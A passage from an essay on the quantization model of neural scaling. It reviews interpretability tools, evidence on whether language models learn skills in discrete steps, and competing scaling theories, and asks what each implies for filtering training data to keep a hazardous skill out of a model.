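Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside networks, might eventually make that search possible. Its most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. If superposition is right, these directions should be the network's features. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed the activity of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which responded to something recognisable, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

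*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) used autoencoders to extract lists of up to 34 million features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in text. Longer lists included rarer concepts, much as the quantization model predicts that larger networks learn rarer skills. But the missing features reflected a limit of the autoencoder, not of Claude, which could name every London borough even though the longest list had features for only about 60% of them.

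A quantum is supposed to be indivisible, but features split when the list gets longer. A single feature for San Francisco in the list of one million features became two in the list of four million and eleven in the longest list. If the number of features for one concept depends on the length of the list, a developer can't count quanta by counting features.

Some features are also not single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. A sparse autoencoder can describe a circle or curved surface only by covering it with many separate directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath calculated in 2025 that an autoencoder might use many of its directions on a few such shapes and miss many rarer features, though they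 could not say whether this happens in practice.

A feature describes what a network represents at one point, whereas a quantum is meant to include the computation that produces and uses that representation. A developer can know the direction for "this code has a bug" without knowing which weights are used to detect the bug. Parameter decomposition is meant to find those weights directly, by splitting the network's parameters into parts that add up to the original network.

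*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's parameters into parts that add up to the original. The network must need only a few parts for any one input, giving nearly the same output with the rest removed, and each part must be as simple as possible. The method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, including networks with more features than dimensions. It took a lot of computation, because each part is as large as the whole network, and was sensitive to its settings.

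*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller parts, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. A trained function predicts which parts matter for a given input. The method then weakens the remaining parts by random amounts and adjusts all the parts until the output stays the same. It was more stable and worked on somewhat larger toy networks. Christensen and Riggs extended it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) and found parts of a small GPT-2 model that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball.

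These parts are the closest candidates for quanta so far because each fits the quantization model's description of a quantum, a piece of the weights that the network needs on some inputs but not on others. The papers did not test whether a network learns each part in a single step, or whether the parts' frequencies of use follow a power law. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the models whose skills worry developers.

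If researchers found such units in a large model, a developer could measure, rather than guess, several quantities that selective exclusion depends on. The developer could count how often the model uses each unit, then use those frequencies to calculate α and the number of extra examples that a missing skill needs. Running the model on the tasks it should keep would show which units are private to a dangerous task. The developer could then delete those units and use the relearning test to check whether the deletion had missed part of the skill.

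## Whether language models learn in discrete steps

The last of the quantization model's four assumptions is that learning is discrete. A filter that misses some examples of a skill might still keep the skill out of a model, or might only weaken it, depending on whether this assumption holds.

### Loss curves for single tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for discrete steps in the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the same text of about 300 billion tokens. The seven models they used have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. They ran each model on about 10 million tokens of test text and recorded its loss on every token. Averaging over the tokens gave the scaling curve with the exponent of 0.083. The same records also gave a curve for each token, showing how the loss on it changes as the models get larger.

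As model size grows, the loss on some tokens stays flat, drops once and stays flat again, as it would if each token depended on one quantum. The loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the tokens with one sharp drop as monogenic (dependent on one quantum) and the others as polygenic (dependent on several).

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" acknowledges that these labels assume the hypothesis is true, and that learning may have no underlying steps. Each of the seven models is also, on average, 2.6 times the size of the next smaller one, so a drop in loss between two neighbours could be a gradual improvement over that interval. And with only one training run at each size, some of the 10 million loss curves would show a sharp drop by chance.

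The distribution of losses across tokens fits the simplest version of the theory badly. If each token had a high loss before the network learned its quantum and a low loss afterwards, as in sparse parity, the losses would form two peaks. In the Pythia models they form only one, near zero. Larger models have near-zero loss on more tokens, as expected if they have learned more quanta. But those tokens add almost nothing to the average loss, which comes mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. Polygenic tokens, whose loss depends on several quanta, could produce this distribution, and so could gradual learning.

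### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues estimated α+1 from 10,000 tokens while trying to find the quanta themselves. They chose tokens to which the smallest Pythia model gave a probability above 90%, leaving out those it could have predicted by copying an earlier phrase. To group the tokens by skill, they measured the angle between the gradients for each pair of tokens and clustered the tokens by these similarities, using a standard algorithm set to find 400 groups.

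Many of the groups made sense. Most contained a single token that the model predicted for a consistent reason, and a few followed a more abstract rule, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The same procedure, applied to a model trained on children's stories, produced one group for the word "time" after "Once upon a" and another for the quotation mark that opens a character's speech.

Michaud and colleagues used the group sizes to test the third hypothesis, that use frequencies follow a power law. With α at 0.083, group size should fall as rank to the power −1.08. They ran the clustering with many numbers of groups, plotted size against rank for each, and measured the slope along the outer edge of all the curves between ranks 100 and 1,000. This gave the slope of −1.24 mentioned earlier, which matches the prediction to within its uncertainty of at least 0.2.

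The researchers' own check suggests that the uncertainty is larger. They built the sparse parity data to have a slope of −1.4, but their method estimated about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is almost twice the gap between the measured and predicted slopes for language.

Even an exact slope would not show that learning is discrete, because the algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not the tokens fall into distinct groups. It also puts each token in only one group, which assumes that each token uses one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic".

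### Jumps that come from the metric

The best-known argument against sudden learning is about how researchers score their tests. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that researchers cannot predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics".

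Counting only completely correct answers can turn steady improvement into a late jump, as in the earlier example of a task with 20 steps. Small tests make this worse. A model that gets each token of a five-token sum right 30% of the time gets the whole sum right only 0.24% of the time. On 100 questions, it would have a 78% chance of getting none right, which would lead a researcher to conclude that it could not add.

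Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the models with token edit distance, which counts how many single-token changes would turn the model's answer into the correct one. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, performance then improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also produced an apparent jump where nobody had reported one, by applying the same harsh kind of scoring to a vision model, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

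Defenders of quanta have two replies. First, a long sum is polygenic, meaning it depends on many quanta, so a score that gives partial credit should rise smoothly as the model learns them one by one. Second, the choice of metric cannot explain sudden drops in the loss, because cross-entropy falls with any increase in the probability of the right token. Cross-entropy drops abruptly in networks trained on sparse parity.

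The second reply is sound but applies to few cases outside artificial tasks. The first makes the hypothesis compatible with any smooth curve, so a smooth curve can no longer count against it. Gokhale (2023) argues instead, in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, that a new capability either exists or doesn't, however researchers score it, and that they can settle the dispute only by examining what has changed inside the network.

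Developers who withhold data to keep a model from learning a skill should take the warning about metrics seriously, whether or not models learn in discrete steps. A model trained on filtered data may score zero on an exact-answer test and still have partly learned the skill. Measuring the probability the model gives to the correct answer would detect this.

### Progress that the loss doesn't show

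A network can learn gradually even when its loss drops suddenly. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on a single parity problem, in which the answer depended on two to four bits in a string of up to 30. For almost every kind of network, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

Barak and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that the network searches blindly until it happens on the right bits. Such a search would make learning fully discrete, because the network would make no progress until the step when it succeeded. It would also be as likely to succeed on the first attempt as on any later one, so some runs should finish very early, but none did in a million runs. The time a network took depended mainly on its starting weights and hardly at all on which random examples it received.

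Their analysis gives a different explanation. From the start of training, the gradient differs slightly between the bits that matter and the rest, and each update widens the gap between their weights. The output stays at chance until the gap is large. For an idealised network, they proved that the error stays at or above 49%, compared with 50% for guessing, for nearly all of the training time before success. Whether the plateau appears depends on the network's design. In two of their configurations, with 100 and 1,000 neurons of an unusual polynomial type, the error fell steadily from the beginning.

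The loss can change in one step while the weights change gradually. If a skill needs 1,000 examples and a filter lets 600 through, the model may fail every test of the skill and still be more than halfway to learning it. Retraining it might then take only about 400 more examples. This inference assumes that other training doesn't erase the partial progress. In Huang and colleagues' small networks, other training did erase it.

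### Training again with a different seed

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues suggested testing whether the sharp drops for single tokens were real by training several models of each size from different random seeds and checking whether the drops persisted. Michaud reported on such a check in 2026, and many of the sharp drops turned out to depend on the seed.

This removes much of the evidence that some tokens are monogenic, but it has two possible explanations. The loss on a token might fall gradually with network size, with random variation that sometimes looks like a drop. Or networks might learn the quantum in one step, but at a size that varies from seed to seed. Something like the second happened in the sparse parity experiments, where some small networks learned a rarer subtask and missed a more common one.

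Comparing individual seeds could distinguish these explanations, but averaging over them can't, because the average would be smooth in both cases. Suppose a team trains ten models of the same size with different seeds. Their losses on the token should scatter around a single value if learning is gradual. If it is discrete, most of the losses should be either low or high, with few in between.

Under the second explanation, two models of the same size, trained in the same way on the same text, can differ in whether they have a skill near the limit of what models of that size can learn. A developer who finds the skill missing after one training run can't assume that it will also be missing after the next.

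### Splitting the average into smaller parts

Because sharp drops in the loss on whole tokens have proved unreliable, some researchers have looked for steps at a finer level. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits the loss by example and by direction of movement in the weights. This addresses polygenic tokens, which depend on several skills. If the network learns each skill by moving its weights in a different direction, separating the directions should separate the skills.

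They picked the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive points in training. For each example and direction, they multiplied the slope of the example's loss in that direction by the distance the weights moved along it, then added a small correction for curvature. Adding up these values over training gives a curve of how much that direction contributed to learning that example. They then grouped examples whose curves had similar shapes.

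The first test used a model with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. One skill in this task is carrying a 1 from the previous column. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit but not carrying. The group richest in carries was 51% carries, compared with 97% when tokens were grouped by direction. In 35.5% of the groups formed by direction, learning sped up most after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. This happened in none of the groups formed by ordinary loss curves.

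They repeated the analysis on a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that lowered the loss overall, 22 had at least one group that fit a simple grammatical label, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The loss curves for whole tokens were smooth except very early in training, but some of the separated curves changed suddenly much later.

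This is the best evidence so far that a smooth loss on real text can contain steps, but it doesn't show that the steps are typical. The method defines a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The hidden breakthroughs therefore show when learning sped up on groups of examples, but little about how abruptly it did so. For each direction, the researchers also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, on average more than half of the English sample. The skills they found were points of grammar in very small models.

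Along some directions, the loss also fell on one kind of text while rising on another. In one case, it fell for phrases that rename a noun ("my brother, a doctor") and rose for similar phrases in lists, in curves that mirrored each other. If quanta were independent, learning one would not make the network worse at another. Withholding one kind of phrase from training could therefore change how well the model learns the other.

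In their September 2026 paper on quantized units, Minniti and colleagues found clearer steps in tasks they built. On 64 small parity problems of varying frequency, each problem's loss dropped at its own time, and the drop in the average loss was about 23 times as wide as a typical single drop. In a second experiment, each problem needed two quanta, one private and one shared with other problems. The loss on one such problem fell to half a bit, paused, and then fell to zero when the network learned the shared quantum. During the pause, the private quantum determined the answer for half of the inputs and left both answers equally likely for the other half.

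They also recovered candidate units from a small transformer that writes numbers in words, using 200 checkpoints from its training. Their method didn't require a unit to appear suddenly, but several of the 13 units they found did. The sum of the 13 curves closely followed the transformer's improvement on new numbers (correlation 0.991). The count depends on a cutoff for how much a unit must explain, and a finer setting gave 22. They have not yet checked whether different training runs yield the same units.

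### The weak quanta hypothesis

By 2026 Michaud had settled on what he calls a "weak quanta hypothesis", in which networks learn some skills discretely but not others. He also said he knew of no clean experiment that could refute the full hypothesis. It is so hard to refute because the polygenic explanation lets a defender divide any smooth curve into more and smaller quanta. In the limit of very many tiny quanta, the hypothesis makes the same predictions as gradual learning.

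The weak version is easier to believe but less useful, because a developer must first know whether a skill has a threshold before calculating it. The experiments in earlier sections give some idea of which skills do. Parity and the invented tasks that Huang and colleagues inserted into language-model training seem to be learned in discrete steps, and both require the network to find a rule that helps little until it is nearly complete. Recall of facts seems to improve gradually, although averaging over many facts could hide the thresholds of individual ones.

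By this reasoning, a hazardous skill is more likely to have a threshold if it requires following an exact procedure than if it requires knowing a lot. A filter that misses a few examples would then work better against the procedural skill. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of skill.

### Exponents for parameters and data

The scaling exponents offer another test, because the quantization model ties the exponent for data, α/(α+1), to the one for parameters, α. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to a large set of training runs, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

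L = floor + A × N^(−a) + B × D^(−b)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and A and B are constants. The fit gave a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, while the model predicts b = 0.25. In 2023 Michaud and colleagues noted that the fitted exponents were slightly closer to their prediction than to being equal.

That support disappeared in 2024, when Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the same formula in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* and got exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The quantization model predicts a data exponent of about 0.26 for that parameter exponent, far below the measured value. For the Pythia models, the measured exponents for training steps were too small. They lay between 0.037 and 0.06, while the parameter exponent of 0.083 implies 0.077.

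One group of models has a parameter exponent of 0.083 and another has 0.35. Much of the difference probably comes from the floor, the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Suppose the floor is 1.8 and a model's loss is 2.4, so the excess is 0.6. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling the parameters cuts the excess to 0.47 and the total loss to 2.27. Fitting a power law to the total loss, without subtracting the floor, would give an exponent of 0.08.

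The quantization model describes excess loss, so 0.35 is probably the better estimate of α for language, if the theory holds. The sizes of the gradient clusters, plotted by rank on log axes, should then have a slope of −1.35. The measured slope of −1.24 is as compatible with that as with −1.08. A skill ten times further along the Q Sequence would then need its frequency multiplied by about 22, rather than 12, to be as common as the earlier skill.

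Minniti and colleagues propose a change that could save the theory, which is to let the number of parameters a quantum takes up grow as a power of its rank k, so that rarer quanta take up more. By calculation, this gives exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 if α is about 0.59 and the number of parameters grows as k to the power 0.68. The quantum at rank 1,000 would then take up about a hundred times as many parameters as the first. Nobody has measured whether rare skills take up that many, and adding a free constant makes any theory easier to fit. The change also raises the multiplication factor for a skill ten times further along to 39.

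### Other explanations of the scaling laws

Several theories produce power laws without quanta, and they imply different effects when a developer withholds the data for one skill. The effects described below are inferences from each theory, since most were not designed to address this question.

The oldest treats learning as the approximation of a smooth function. In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), Sharma and Kaplan assume that the data lie on a surface with d dimensions, far fewer than the raw input has. A network with N parameters can cover this surface with about N flat patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide. A flat patch misses a curved surface by an amount proportional to the square of its width, so the squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width:

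error ∝ N^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.35 would mean that language has about 11 effective dimensions, and 0.083 would mean about 48. A larger network has finer patches everywhere rather than new skills. Withholding the examples of a skill leaves a hole in the surface, which the network fills by extending the patches around it. If the hole is small and the surroundings are well covered, the network does nearly as well as before. If the hole covers a whole subject, the network does badly in the middle and better near the edges. On this theory, a developer who withholds examples of one narrow skill but keeps all the similar ones should expect little effect.

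In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) explains when each model applies using percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when random links join neighbouring points. Depending on how densely the links form, the data either break into many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, or mostly join one giant cluster. The separate clusters act like discrete subtasks, much as in the quantization model, and the giant cluster acts like Sharma and Kaplan's surface. A network trained without a skill's data can therefore infer part of the skill from related data if the skill belongs to the giant cluster, but not if it forms its own cluster.

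Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from superposition, the overlap of features in a network's layers. If superposition is weak, a network represents only the most frequent features, and the loss depends on how feature frequency falls with rank, as in the quantization model. If it is strong, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. Random directions in a layer of width m have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the loss is inversely proportional to the width. Liu, Liu and Gore found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined.

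A language model's parameter count, N, is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width. If developers increase depth in proportion to width, N grows as the cube of the width. If loss is inversely proportional to width, it then falls as N^(−1/3), close to the exponent of 0.35 in the refitted Chinchilla law.

An imperfect data filter would work less well under strong superposition than in the quantization model. In the quantization model, a small network has no room for rare quanta, so the few examples a filter misses do not teach it the withheld skill. Under strong superposition, even a small network gives every feature in its data a direction, however rare the feature is. The skill would be missing only if the filter caught almost every example. Otherwise it would be present but noisy, and would become clearer as the network grew wider. Removing one skill would also not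 make room for the next quantum, but would slightly reduce interference among the remaining skills.

Gokhale's semantic landscape keeps the discrete steps but drops the list of separate skills. At any point in training, a network runs one algorithm for turning inputs into outputs, and training moves it from one algorithm to another along the links of a graph. More parameters add algorithms to the graph, because a larger network can express more of them, and more data add links between them. Some moves are slow because there is a barrier: the network has to pass through a worse algorithm first. Gokhale assumes that the heights of these barriers follow an exponential distribution, and derives from this power laws in which data and training steps have the same exponent. The exponent for parameters can differ, so the theory is compatible with 0.35 and 0.37 but does not predict them.

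This theory does contain a threshold in training set size. Below it, the graph splits into disconnected parts and no path leads from memorising the examples to the algorithm that works on new ones, no matter how long training continues. Just above it, a path exists but the network takes a long time to find it. In Gokhale's formula, this time is inversely proportional to the distance above the threshold, so a dataset 10% above it takes ten times as long as one 100% above it.

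Withholding a skill's examples removes links. The network still reaches the skill if other routes remain; otherwise it loses both the skill and whatever lay beyond it on that route. The threshold depends on the whole training set, so a developer could not calculate it by counting one skill's examples. Gokhale also allows for networks that sometimes learn quanta out of order, and suggests that how useful one quantum is may depend on which others the network has.

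### If learning is smooth

Suppose an unfiltered training set contains 10,000 examples of a skill. If learning is discrete, suppose the model learns the skill once it has seen a threshold of 1,000 examples. If learning is gradual, suppose the excess loss on the skill is proportional to the number of its examples raised to the power −0.37, the exponent for data in the refitted Chinchilla law. That exponent describes text as a whole, so applying it to a single skill is an assumption.

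| Share of examples the filter removes | Examples left | Discrete learning | Excess loss on the skill if learning is smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | Skill learned | 1.3 times the unfiltered level |
| 80% | 2,000 | Skill learned | 1.8 times |
| 95% | 500 | Skill absent | 3 times |
| 99.9% | 10 | Skill absent | 13 times |

The figures for smooth learning stop rising once the loss reaches that of a model with no knowledge of the skill. If learning is discrete, the filter has no effect until it removes 90% of the examples, and removing more changes nothing. If learning is smooth, each improvement in the filter weakens the skill further, but a realistic filter never eliminates it.

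A weak skill can still cause harm when the user can try repeatedly and see which attempts succeed. If a model writes a working exploit in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of producing at least one working exploit in 50 attempts. So a developer who expects smooth learning can't assume that a large drop in the score means the skill has been excluded, and should measure how often the model succeeds when given many tries.

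Smooth learning makes it easier to add a skill, because every example helps, though with diminishing returns. Training on 25 times as many examples of error-spotting would reduce the excess loss on it by about 70%, whereas in the quantization model with α at 0.4, the same increase would let the model learn a skill whose frequency rank is ten times its current limit.

A developer can find out which case applies to a particular skill without resolving the full hypothesis. They could train a few dozen small models on the same text with different numbers of examples of that skill, using several seeds for each number, and score the models by the probability they give to correct answers. If the scores fell into two separate groups with few in between, that would indicate a threshold. If they formed a single group that rose steadily with the number of examples, the developer would have to plan for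 a weaker skill. The result might not carry over to a model a thousand times larger, so the developer would need to repeat the test at several sizes to see whether the pattern and the number of examples at which it appears stay the same.
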